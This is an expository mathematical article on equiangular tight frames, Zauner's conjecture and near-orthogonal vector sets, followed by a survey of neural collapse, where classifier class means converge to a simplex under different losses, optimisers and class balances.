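Simplexes can serve as building blocks for larger ETFs. Label six coordinates with the six pairs of numbers from 1 to 4. Each number belongs to three pairs, so assign it those three coordinates and place a tetrahedron there:

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1), all divided by √3.

This makes 16 vectors in six dimensions. Two vectors from the same tetrahedron have overlap −1/3. Two from different tetrahedra share only one nonzero coordinate, the one for the pair containing both numbers, so their overlap is 1/3 or −1/3. The Welch bound is √(10/(6 × 15)) = 1/3, so the four tetrahedra together form an ETF. The same construction yields infinitely many ETFs from other Steiner systems, which are collections of equal-sized blocks in which every two points lie together in exactly one block.

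Modular arithmetic gives examples with complex entries. The differences between the numbers 1, 2 and 4, taken modulo 7, include each of 1 to 6 exactly once. Let ω = e^(2πi/7) and form the vectors (ω^j, ω^(2j), ω^(4j))/√3 for j = 0, …, 6. The squared overlap of any two different vectors is (3 + ω + ω^2 + … + ω^6)/9. The powers of ω in this expression sum to −1, so every squared overlap is 2/9, the square of the Welch bound for seven vectors in three dimensions.

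*Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Matthew Fickus and Dustin Mixon, 2015) collects the known cases. The main sources of ETFs are Steiner systems, difference sets such as {1, 2, 4}, strongly regular graphs, and conference matrices (for n = 2d).

In three complex dimensions, ETFs with more than three vectors exist only for n = 4, 6, 7 and 9. Five vectors are impossible because the complement would be five equiangular lines in two complex dimensions, where the limit is four. Eight vectors satisfy Gerzon's bound for both the frame and its complement, but Magsino and colleagues cite a classification by Ferenc Szöllősi that rules out this case. In 2019 they described the general question of which complex ETFs exist as open.

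### Zauner's conjecture

The most famous part of that question concerned the largest possible complex ETFs, which have n = d² vectors and overlap 1/√(d+1). Physicists call them SICs, short for symmetric informationally complete measurements. In his 1999 thesis, Gerhard Zauner conjectured that every dimension d has a SIC generated from a single vector by shifting its coordinates cyclically and multiplying them by powers of e^(2πi/d).

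*Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)* (Van Loo and Oggier, 2026) gives the example (0, 1, −1)/√2 in three dimensions. Three shifts and three choices of multipliers produce nine vectors. Two vectors with different shifts have only one coordinate where both are nonzero, so their absolute overlap is 1/2. Two vectors with the same shift have an overlap of the same size as (ω + ω²)/2 = −1/2, where ω is now e^(2πi/3). The absolute overlap is therefore 1/2 for every pair, and the nine lines are equiangular.

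Researchers found SICs in many dimensions by computer, but for decades they had no construction that worked in every dimension. In *A Constructive Approach to Zauner's Conjecture* (2025), Marcus Appleby, Steven Flammia and Gene Kopp proposed one for every d above 3. They write down a "ghost SIC", a set of matrices that satisfies equations like those of a SIC but isn't Hermitian. Then they apply a Galois automorphism, a symmetry of a number system such as the one that exchanges √2 and −√2. Such a symmetry preserves every polynomial equation with rational coefficients, and the right one turns the ghost into a true SIC. The proof depended on an unproved identity that makes the ghost matrices projections, and on an unproved case of the Stark conjectures in number theory, which supplies the automorphism.

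Both gaps closed within weeks in autumn 2026. Danylo Radchenko and Campbell Wheeler proved the identity in *Real quadratic fields and finite quantum dilogarithms I* (2026). Appleby, Flammia and Kopp extended the proof on 30 September in *The twisted convolution identity and ghost r-SICs from finite quantum dilogarithms* (2026) and explained that the automorphism was still missing. A preprint of 4 October, *Stark Units for Real Quadratic Fields and Reciprocity Laws*, supplied the necessary laws. Van Loo and Oggier note that this proves Zauner's conjecture.

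The theorem also helps when the number of vectors n is only slightly larger than the dimension d. In Magsino and colleagues' proof of the Bukh–Cox bound, the extremal case is repeated copies of a SIC in n−d dimensions. Since SICs exist in every dimension, complex vectors can attain the bound whenever (n−d)² divides n.

Neural networks normally have real activations, so they cannot use a SIC directly. But each complex coordinate can be written as two real ones. If d is even, a SIC in d/2 complex dimensions, with iw added for each vector w, gives d²/2 real vectors in d dimensions with coherence at most √(2/(d+2)). This coherence is about 1.4 times the Welch bound, and the number of vectors is almost as large as Gerzon's limit allows.

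### Just past Gerzon's limit

The matrices ww^T − I/d, which turned Rankin's simplex bound into the Welch bound, also show what happens when n exceeds d(d+1)/2. The matrices then outnumber their dimension by at least two, so by Rankin's orthoplex bound at least one cosine between them is zero or more. That means

μ ≥ 1/√d.

Some sets reach this new bound. One example in four dimensions consists of the four coordinate vectors and the eight vectors (1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2. Of those eight, the vectors with an even number of minus signs form an orthonormal basis, and so do those with an odd number. Vectors from different bases always have absolute overlap 1/2, so the full set has 12 vectors with coherence 1/2 = 1/√4. An equiangular set in four dimensions could have at most 10.

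Mathematicians call such bases mutually unbiased. If d is a power of 4, Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, give d/2 + 1 of them. Together they contain d(d+2)/2 real vectors with coherence 1/√d. These vectors form a tight frame because they are a union of orthonormal bases, but they are not equiangular because vectors in the same basis have overlap 0.

At most d+1 mutually unbiased bases can exist in C^d. This many exist whenever d is a power of a prime (*No complete set of mutually unbiased bases in C^6 without Fourier vanishing*, 2026). The first dimension not covered is six, where Zauner separately conjectured that at most three exist. Cárdenes Wuttig and Tindall proved this with a computer-assisted classification showing that no set of three extends to a fourth. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics also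 contains a computer-assisted proof.

### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors

If coherence can be as large as a fixed tolerance ε, such as 0.2, a random construction already gives a number of vectors that grows exponentially with the dimension.

If each coordinate of each vector is set to 1/√d or −1/√d independently and with equal probability, the overlap of two vectors is the average of d independent random signs. For any t > 0, the expected value of e^(t × sum of the signs) is (cosh t)^d, which is at most e^(dt²/2). The probability that the sum is at least εd is therefore at most e^(dt²/2 − tεd), which equals e^(−dε²/2) when t = ε. The same bound holds for negative overlaps by symmetry, so a given pair has an absolute overlap of at least ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2).

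There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than n² e^(−dε²/2). If

n ≤ e^(dε²/4),

this is less than one, so at least one outcome has no bad pairs. With ε = 0.2, the formula guarantees about 22,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions and about 490 million in 2,000. Doubling the dimension squares the number of vectors.

An upper bound comes from the higher-order Welch bounds, in the form that Datta and colleagues give. As before, let B be the binomial coefficient "d+r−1 choose r". If r is large enough that Bε^(2r) ≤ 1/2, the bound for that r implies that n is at most 2B. For small ε, a suitable r is a constant multiple of ε²d, which gives

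n ≤ e^(C d ε² log(1/ε))

for some constant C. Noga Alon proved a bound of this form from a general result about the rank of matrices close to the identity. The exponent matches the random construction except for the constant and the factor log(1/ε).

Researchers are still improving such estimates. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes exponentially better bounds on the size of binary codes and similar results for points on high-dimensional spheres. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the proofs and formalized them in Lean.

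### Lines that all meet at one fixed angle

Exponential growth in the number of vectors depends on letting the overlaps vary below ε. If every absolute overlap must equal a fixed number α, the maximum number of vectors grows only linearly with d.

A simple construction gives every vector the same component of length √α along one common direction. It divides the other d−1 dimensions into orthogonal subspaces of dimension k−1 and places a simplex of k vectors, scaled to length √(1−α), in each. Vectors from different simplexes overlap only along the common direction, so their overlap is α. Vectors from the same simplex have overlap α − (1−α)/(k−1), which equals −α if k−1 = (1−α)/(2α). For α = 1/3, this gives k = 2, so the simplexes are opposite pairs and there are 2(d−1) vectors. For α = 1/5, the simplexes are triangles and there are about 3(d−1)/2 vectors.

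In *Equiangular lines with a fixed angle* (2021), Zilin Jiang, Jonathan Tidor, Yuan Yao, Shengtong Zhang and Yufei Zhao proved that these numbers are optimal once d is large enough. More generally, if k is the smallest number of points in a graph whose largest adjacency eigenvalue is (1−α)/(2α), the maximum for large d is k(d−1)/(k−1), rounded down. If no such graph exists, the maximum is d plus a term that grows more slowly than d.

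The proof uses the fact that in a connected graph whose points have a bounded number of neighbours, the second-largest eigenvalue cannot occur very often. Fitting many more than d lines into d dimensions requires one particular eigenvalue to occur very often, so the graph must break up into many small pieces, each of which reduces the number of dimensions needed by one.

In 4,096 dimensions, at most 8,190 lines can all have absolute overlap exactly 1/3. If the overlaps only have to be at most 1/3, the random construction gives more than 10^49 lines. Gerzon's bound gives a higher limit than 8,190, one that is quadratic in the dimension d, because it allows the shared overlap to shrink as d grows.

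### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

Some language models have activations with 4,096 dimensions. The largest real ETF in that many dimensions is the simplex, with 4,097 vectors, although Gerzon's bound allows up to 8,390,656.

The formula for n rules out every size in between. An ETF with more than 4,097 vectors needs an odd m with n = 4096(m² − 1)/(m² − 4096). The only exception is n = 2d, which is impossible here because d is even. The denominator is odd, so it shares no factor with 4,096 and must divide m² − 1. It must then also divide (m² − 1) − (m² − 4096) = 4,095. This leaves m = 65, 67, …, 89, for which the denominator is 129, 393, 665, 945 and so on up to 3,825, and none of these divides 4,095.

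Coming close to the Welch bound is much easier than reaching it. Since 4,096 is a power of 4, the Kerdock construction gives 2,049 bases of 4,096 vectors each, or 8,392,704 vectors with coherence exactly 1/64 ≈ 0.0156. That number of vectors slightly exceeds Gerzon's limit, so no set of that size has lower coherence. Taking 245 of the bases gives just over a million vectors with coherence 0.01563, about 0.2% above the Welch bound of 0.01559 for a million vectors.

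A million random vectors have a higher coherence, about 7/64 ≈ 0.11. Their overlaps follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/64, and about one of the 500 billion pairs should have an overlap more than seven standard deviations from zero.

Codes can fit far more vectors below that level. One construction labels the 4,096 coordinates with the elements of a finite field of that size. Each polynomial with only odd-degree terms then gives a vector whose coordinates are all 1/64 or −1/64, with each sign set by one bit computed from the polynomial's value at that element. Results going back to André Weil limit the overlap of two such vectors to (d − 1)/64 for polynomials of degree at most d.

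| Set of vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Number of vectors | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex | 4,097 | 0.0002 |
| Kerdock bases | 8,392,704 | 0.0156 |
| Polynomials of degree up to 3 | 16,777,216 | at most 0.031 |
| Polynomials of degree up to 5 | 6.9 × 10^10 | at most 0.063 |
| Polynomials of degree up to 7 | 2.8 × 10^14 | at most 0.094 |
| Random vectors | 1,000,000 | about 0.11 |

For small tolerances, the maximum number of vectors is uncertain by a huge factor. With ε = 0.1, the random argument guarantees about 28,000 vectors, the polynomial construction gives 2.8 × 10^14, and the higher-order Welch bounds allow up to about 10^220.

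Random vectors are much closer to optimal in root-mean-square overlap. Theirs is 1/64, almost exactly the Welch bound for a million vectors. The Kerdock set's advantage is that it has no unusually close pairs. So a root-mean-square overlap near the Welch bound is no evidence that training has arranged a million feature directions well, since random directions have it too.

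## Why do class means converge to a simplex?

The simplex is the only real ETF with more vectors than dimensions that exists in every dimension, and image classifiers produce it. Papyan and colleagues found this by training classifiers for much longer than they needed to fit the training data. They used three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the thousand object classes of ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of images. They tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of architecture and dataset, training 480 networks in total.

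All the networks minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It converts the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. This is above zero even when the correct class has the highest score, so training can keep reducing the loss after the training errors have gone. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. In their plots it begins when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet.

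### The four properties

Let μ_c be the average activation of class c before centring, and m_c the centred class mean. M and W are the matrices whose columns are the class means m_c and the weight vectors w_c. Σ_within is the covariance of the activations around their own class means, and Σ_between is the covariance of the class means. Neural collapse consists of four limits:

| Property | Limit | Measurement |
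| --- | --- | --- |
| NC1: variability collapse | Σ_within → 0 | trace of Σ_within Σ_between†, divided by n |
| NC2: convergence to a simplex | the m_c have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(n−1) | variation in length; standard deviation of the cosines; their average distance from −1/(n−1) |
| NC3: self-duality | W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 | squared size of this difference |
| NC4: nearest class centre | the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest μ_c | share of test images where the two rules disagree |

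The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_between only in the directions along which the class means differ. The measure for NC1 therefore compares the scatter within classes to the distances between classes. ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. All these measures fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase.

If the classifier is optimal for its activations, the first two properties imply the others. Papyan and colleagues prove this for squared loss and for the classifier with the largest margin. With squared loss and NC1, the best weights are the pseudo-inverse of M. Because the class means form a simplex, the nonzero singular values of M are all equal. Its pseudo-inverse is therefore a multiple of its transpose, and each weight vector is proportional to its class mean. The class with the highest score is then the one whose mean m_c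 has the largest inner product with the centred activation. Since the class means have equal lengths, this is also the class with the nearest mean.

On its own, NC4 is weak evidence of collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that it held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other properties did. The cosines in NC2 are also less informative when there are many classes. For ImageNet the target cosine is −0.001, and the cosines between a thousand random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically differ from it by only about 0.02.

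### Does collapse improve accuracy?

Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy at the first epoch (pass through the training data) with no training errors and at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR100 and both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

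They also measured the smallest change to a test image that would alter its label, relative to the size of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 during the terminal phase, so a few combinations must have gained far more than the rest.

These gains are hard to credit to the simplex. The learning rate dropped by a factor of ten twice during training, which often improves accuracy by itself. Papyan and colleagues also picked, for each combination, the learning rate that gave the best test result at the last epoch, which biases the comparison towards that epoch.

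Zhao and colleagues separated collapse from accuracy more cleanly by blending two optimisers, one that produces collapse and one that doesn't, in varying proportions. The measures of collapse improved smoothly as the share of the first optimiser grew, while validation accuracy on MNIST hardly changed.

In theory the simplex does protect against noise. Suppose each activation is a class mean of length at most 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². When σ is small, nearly all errors are confusions between the two closest means, and the error rate falls roughly like e^(−D²/(8σ²)), where D is the distance between those means. By Rankin's simplex bound, D² is at most 2n/(n−1) for n classes, and only the simplex reaches this maximum. Papyan and colleagues conclude that an ideal designer of features would choose the simplex.

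But the designer would lose little by choosing orthogonal means, for which D² = 2. Compared with them, the simplex increases the exponent by 11% for ten classes and by 0.1% for a thousand. Cross-entropy training also involves no such noise, so this argument doesn't explain how networks reach the simplex.

### Activations as free variables

Most explanations use the "unconstrained features model", a simplification that *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced. It drops the earlier layers and treats the last-layer activations of every training image as free variables, optimised together with the classifier. The idea is that a large network can map each training image to almost any activations. The model doesn't include the images themselves, so it can't be used to study performance on new ones.

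NC1 is easy to derive in this model. With the weights fixed, both cross-entropy and squared loss are convex functions of the activation. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so replacing every activation in a class with the class average cannot raise the loss. It also reduces the total squared length of the activations unless they were already equal. If training penalises that length, all activations of a class are therefore equal at the optimum. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, use this argument to prove NC1 for squared loss with any choice of label vectors.

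### Why cross-entropy is lowest at the simplex

Lu and Steinerberger start from one activation u_i and one weight vector v_i for each class, all of length 1 and with no biases. Without a limit on length, the loss could fall forever by scaling everything up. It equals

L = the sum over i of log(1 + the sum over j ≠ i of e^⟨v_j − v_i, u_i⟩).

Suppose first that the readout is tied, with v_i = αu_i for some α > 0. Class i then contributes log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(α(⟨u_j, u_i⟩ − 1))) to the loss. Let U = u_1 + … + u_n.

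1. The exponential is convex, so for each i the average of e^(α⟨u_j, u_i⟩) over the other classes is at least e^(α(⟨U, u_i⟩ − 1)/(n−1)). The exponential is strictly convex, so equality forces u_i to have the same cosine with every other vector.
2. The function log(1 + ae^(bt)) is convex in t for positive a and b. Applying Jensen's inequality again, this time to the average over i, replaces each ⟨U, u_i⟩ with the average ‖U‖²/n. Equality forces ⟨U, u_i⟩ to be the same for every class.
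3. Since ‖U‖² is at least zero, dropping it can only lower the expression. Equality forces the vectors to sum to zero.

Together these give

L ≥ n log(1 + (n−1)e^(−αn/(n−1))).

At equality, the vectors sum to zero and all their pairwise cosines are equal, so they form a simplex. For three classes with α = 1, the loss per class is 0.369 at the simplex and 0.551 for three orthogonal vectors.

The inequality holds in any dimension d, but n vectors can form a simplex only if d is at least n−1. With more than d+1 classes, the bound still holds but cannot be attained, so the class means must form a different arrangement.

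Now let the weight vectors differ from the activations. The same two uses of Jensen's inequality leave an expression that is smallest when

n(⟨v_1, u_1⟩ + … + ⟨v_n, u_n⟩) − ⟨V, U⟩

is largest, where V is the sum of the weight vectors. This is n times the sum of the inner products between the *centred* weights and the *centred* activations. Since all the vectors have length 1, it is at most n². Reaching n² requires both sets to sum to zero already and v_i to equal u_i for every class. A tied readout is therefore a consequence of minimising the loss, and the previous argument then gives the simplex.

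The sums vanish because a component shared by all the weight vectors adds the same number to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When length is limited, such a component uses up length that could otherwise help separate the classes.

### Squared loss and the path of training

With squared loss, the target scores are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The unconstrained features model can match these targets exactly in many ways. Stretching the activations along some direction and shrinking the weights along it by the same factor leaves every score unchanged, so a badly distorted simplex fits the labels as well as a regular one, and the loss can't explain the shape without a penalty on the length of the activations and weights.

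Mixon and colleagues studied how gradient descent moves when it starts near zero. They simulated three classes with three images each in 15 dimensions. The smaller the starting values, the closer the result came to a regular simplex.

The explanation uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With N images per class, one part of the starting point grows like e^(√N t) while the rest stays bounded, so the growing part eventually dominates. In that part, the weight vectors sum to zero and each activation is proportional to the weight vector of its class.

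A run that starts exactly in that subspace, with the bias equal for all classes, remains there. Each eigenvalue λ of the Gram matrix W^T W then follows the equation

dλ/dt = 2λ(√N − λ).

Under gradient flow, an eigenvalue of W^T W that starts at zero stays there, and every other one rises or falls to √N. Because the nonzero eigenvalues become equal, the weight vectors become a tight frame in the space they span. If W starts with rank n−1, the limit is W^T W = √N(I − J/n), where J is the all-ones matrix. This is a scaled Gram matrix of a simplex.

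The exponential growth comes from a linear approximation that holds near zero. Mixon and colleagues checked only numerically that the whole path stays close to the subspace, so their proof doesn't cover every small random start.

### Reaching the simplex with cross-entropy

Cross-entropy without a length penalty has no minimum at all, since longer vectors always reduce the loss once every image is correctly classified. The question is then which *direction* the weights and activations grow in. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, relate it to the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. They prove that, with H as the matrix of activations,

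smallest margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(n−1)√N),

and that only a collapsed solution with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reaches this limit. Gradient flow that has separated the classes converges in direction to a critical point of the problem of maximising the margin for a given total length.

Some critical points are not simplices. Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes whose activations lie at the corners of a square centered at the origin. With a tied readout and unit vectors, the margin is 1, compared with 4/3 for a tetrahedron. Yet at the square the gradient is parallel to the weights and activations, so gradient flow lengthens them without changing their directions.

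The square is unstable if there is a third dimension. Lifting one pair of opposite corners slightly out of the plane and lowering the other pair reduces the loss at the same total length, and continuing the motion produces a tetrahedron. Ji and colleagues prove that every arrangement other than the optimal collapsed one can be moved in some direction that similarly reduces the loss. They also trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay (the usual penalty on the size of the weights), and all their measures of collapse improved.

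Training can still converge to an unstable point that has an escape direction if it starts on a path leading into that point. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gave the first proof of convergence for more than two classes with cross-entropy and no penalty. The proof covers the unconstrained features model when the number of classes is a power of 2 and the starting weights are built from Hadamard matrices, which have entries ±1 and orthogonal rows. With these starting weights, only n−1 singular values change during training, and neural collapse means that they all end up in equal proportion.

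Garrod and colleagues show that training always converges to the simplex if all the singular values start above zero, but not necessarily quickly or directly. With eight or more classes, the distance from the simplex can increase for a long time before it falls. Progress slows exponentially as the vectors grow, so a run can stay near an unstable arrangement for an arbitrarily long time. Small random starting values make such detours unlikely, because the first phase of training already pushes the scores towards the simplex.

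### The choice of optimiser

Zhao and colleagues trained small VGG and ResNet networks more than 3,900 times with six optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam produced neural collapse, but AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, did not. Adam rescales each weight's gradient according to that gradient's recent size. Adam and AdamW differ only in whether they apply weight decay before or after this rescaling, with Adam applying it before and AdamW after.

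In a collapsed network, the weight vectors must sum to zero. For an image with activation h, the gradient for w_c is h times the predicted probability of class c, minus h if c is the correct class. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient steps therefore never change the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially.

Rescaling each weight separately destroys this cancellation. In the extreme case where the update uses only the gradient's sign, one class moves one way and each of the other n−1 classes moves the same distance the other way. Zhao and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the sum settles above zero when there are more than two classes and weight decay is applied after the rescaling, as in AdamW. If decay is applied before the rescaling, the sum can return to zero, provided the learning rate shrinks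 suitably.

Some of the properties can hold without the others. The best AdamW run had an NC2 measure of 0.14, slightly lower than the best runs of SGD and Adam, but its NC3 measure was 0.49, against 0.13 for SGD. Its class means were close to a simplex, but its weight vectors didn't match them. Part of this mismatch may be harmless, because adding the same vector to every weight vector doesn't change the probabilities.

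Zhao and colleagues consider weight decay essential in training runs of practical length. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Ji and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. Without decay, SGD leaves the sum of the weight vectors fixed while the vectors slowly grow. The sum therefore shrinks relative to the vectors, and the network still approaches the simplex, but very slowly.

### Centring turns orthogonal vectors into a simplex

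NC2 concerns class means after centring, and centring can create a simplex by itself. Take n orthogonal unit vectors e_1, …, e_n and subtract their average, e. The inner product of any e_i with e is 1/n, and so is the squared length of e. Therefore

⟨e_i − e, e_j − e⟩ = ⟨e_i, e_j⟩ − 1/n − 1/n + 1/n = ⟨e_i, e_j⟩ − 1/n.

Suppose we subtract the mean of the n coordinate vectors in n dimensions from each of them. The inner product of the ith and jth centred vectors is then 1 − 1/n if i = j and −1/n otherwise, so the cosine between two different centred vectors is −1/(n−1). For example, the three coordinate vectors in three dimensions become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its rearrangements, which are the vertices of an equilateral triangle.

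Centring also turns any n vectors of equal length with equal pairwise cosines below 1 into a perfect simplex, even if every cosine is 0.9. So we can't tell from NC2 whether the raw means point away from each other, are orthogonal, or nearly coincide.

Many networks apply ReLU just before the classifier, so their activations have no negative entries. Two such vectors can't have a negative inner product, so the raw class means can't form a simplex. The widest angle possible between them is 90 degrees. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives that the raw means of shallow networks become orthogonal and form a simplex once centred. *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) reports the same result with a loss that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Without ReLU, the raw means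 form a simplex.

In their standard forms, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet feed non-negative activations to the classifier, so the raw means in the original experiments can't have formed simplexes either. The ImageNet networks also had room for orthogonal means, since their last layers have about 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions for 1,000 classes. Orthogonal class directions don't overlap, so a simplex measured after subtracting the global mean need not involve any superposition.

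The raw class means also depend on the classifier's bias. With squared loss, each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the labels are orthogonal. Massion and colleagues show that an unpenalised bias equals the average label. The weights then have to produce only the centred labels, which form a simplex, and so do the raw means. Without a bias, the weights have to produce the labels themselves, and the raw means are orthogonal. When the bias is penalised, the cosine between two raw means is −β/(n−β), where β falls from 1 to 0 as the penalty grows. Centring the means gives the same simplex in every case.

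The match between weights and class means also depends on the labels. Rotating the label vectors changes the optimal weights accordingly but not the optimal class means, so NC3 fails, although the weights and class means still agree up to a rotation.

### Unequal classes

The proofs that class means converge to a simplex treat all classes alike, and the experiments used the same number of images for each class. If some classes have far fewer images than others, the simplex is no longer optimal. Cong Fang, Hangfeng He, Qi Long and Weijie Su showed in 2021 that, once the imbalance passes a threshold, the weight vectors of the small classes merge into one, so the network can't tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse.

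Squared loss without a bias gives a simple version of the effect. Suppose there are T images in all, N_c of them in class c, and penalties λ_W and λ_H on the squared lengths of the weights and activations. Let p be the score that the images of class c receive for their own class, ideally 1. Choosing the cheapest lengths that produce p, the cost of the class is

(N_c/2T)(1 − p)² + p√(λ_W λ_H N_c).

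The first term is the error, which grows in proportion to the number of images in the class. The second is the penalty for keeping a direction for the class, which grows only with the square root of that number. If N_c is below T² λ_W λ_H, the sum is smallest at p = 0. With 10,000 images in total and λ_W = λ_H = 0.001, every class with fewer than 100 images has a zero weight vector.

Garrod and colleagues cite later work by Thrampoulidis and others that describes the optimal geometry for cross-entropy as a function of class imbalance and the number of classes. This geometry moves away from the simplex gradually.

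### Training images and test images

NC1 to NC3 are measurements on training data and weights. In 2022, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran argued that collapse on the training set is an optimisation phenomenon, and that we should not expect it on new images. They found that test activations did not collapse in the same way. In some of their experiments, longer training also made the last-layer activations less useful for other tasks.

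The original accuracy figures imply that test activations can't have collapsed onto the correct means. Under NC4, the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean. The ImageNet DenseNet had a final test accuracy of 62.4%, so almost 38% of test images were closer to a wrong class's mean than to their own.

### Deep models and low rank

The unconstrained features model has one layer of weights above the free activations. If there are more layers, and the squared weights of each are penalized, a simplex can have a higher total loss than other arrangements.

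If L linear layers multiply to give a singular value s, the penalty on squared weights is smallest when each layer contributes s^(1/L). With a penalty of half the squared weights, this singular value then adds (L/2)s^(2/L), which for two layers is simply s. For many layers, s^(2/L) is close to 1 whatever the size of a nonzero s, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values. A simplex of n class means has n−1 of them. A classifier can work with only two, because n points on a circle can each have a higher inner product with themselves than with any other point, although the margins become small.

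*CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, cites a proof by Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert that such lower-rank solutions achieve lower loss than neural collapse in some versions of the deep unconstrained features model. The proof concerns collapse across several nonlinear layers. Garrod and Keating extended the result to cross-entropy in 2024 and suggested that collapse remains common in practice because collapsed solutions take up more of the loss landscape than the better low-rank ones, so training is more likely to end at one.

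### ResNets and transformers

Depth has the opposite effect in networks with residual connections, where each block adds a correction to its input. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and get closer to exact collapse as blocks are added. The proof applies to networks that also normalise their activations, with either cross-entropy or squared loss. With cross-entropy the classifier weights form a simplex, and with squared loss and no final bias they are orthogonal.

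This case differs from the previous one in how much the inner layers add to the weight penalty. Suppose the activations must move a distance D between the input and the last layer. With L residual blocks, each block needs to move them by only D/L. If a block has one linear layer, its weights can be of that order, and the sum of their squares over all blocks is about D²/L, which goes to zero as L grows. The network can then place its activations with almost no weight penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes.

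If a block has two linear layers, the correction is a product of two weights, each of order √(D/L), so the total penalty no longer vanishes. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the penalty itself to shrink to zero in that case.

The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss but doesn't show whether training reaches it. In experiments on image datasets, Súkeník and colleagues found more collapse in deeper ResNets and vision transformers, but proofs about training still concern much smaller networks. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) takes the actual data into account and proves that gradient-based training reaches NC1 in certain three-layer networks, in the limit of very wide layers.

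### Fixing the classifier in advance

If training ends at a simplex anyway, one can set the classifier weights to a simplex at the start and train only the earlier layers. Zhihui Zhu and colleagues tried this in 2021 and also reduced the last layer to as many dimensions as there were classes. These changes cut the memory needed for a ResNet18 by more than 20% without loss of accuracy.

On ordinary balanced data, a fixed simplex therefore mostly saves resources. It could help more where normal training would produce something else. With unequal classes, fixing the weight vectors prevents those of small classes from merging. A fixed simplex could also help when classes arrive over time with only a few examples each, since one can reserve a corner for each future class. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to radar images,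 cites work in which a fixed simplex classifier did better than one that started from orthogonal weights. It also cites the view that practical networks rarely collapse perfectly without extra regularisation.

Every rotation of a simplex is equally good in theory, but if the weights are fixed in advance, the chosen rotation may be much further than others from the activations of a partly trained network. *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) therefore computes the simplex nearest to the current class means during training and steers the network towards it. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) leaves the weights free but normalises them and the activations, and uses a loss that is minimised when the weights and class means form the same simplex. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses simplexes in earlier layers.

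All these methods assume that every two classes are equally different. A simplex puts the mean for cats as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for lorries, so anything the network has learned about similarities between classes must be stored outside the class means.

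## What replaces the simplex when there are too many classes for the dimension?

A simplex of n vectors spans n−1 dimensions, so it doesn't fit into d dimensions when n exceeds d+1. Many networks have far more classes than that. A language model classifies each context by its next token (a word or part of a word), and the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. In face recognition every person is a class, and in document retrieval every document is one. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) mentions applications with millions of classes in 512 dimensions.

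Larger ETFs and other sets with the lowest possible coherence are not necessarily good replacements for the simplex, because coherence penalizes a cosine of −1 as much as a cosine of +1. With cross-entropy, a cosine of −1 between an activation and the weight vector of a wrong class is ideal, because it gives that class the lowest possible score.

### Four classes in the plane

Suppose the activations and weights have length 1 and the readout is tied. Networks of this kind usually divide the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The loss for class i is then

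log(1 + the sum over j ≠ i of e^((⟨w_j, w_i⟩ − 1)/τ)).

Four classes in the plane have the lowest coherence when their vectors lie on four lines 45 degrees apart. Each vector's sign determines which way it points along its line, but whatever signs we choose, two of the vectors will be 45 degrees apart. Otherwise all neighbours would be at right angles and the vectors would form a square, which puts them on only two lines. The table compares the four-line arrangement with the square, and also compares two arrangements of six classes in three dimensions, using the best choice of signs.

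| Arrangement | Coherence | Largest cosine | Loss per class at τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0.627 |
| Four lines 45° apart | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
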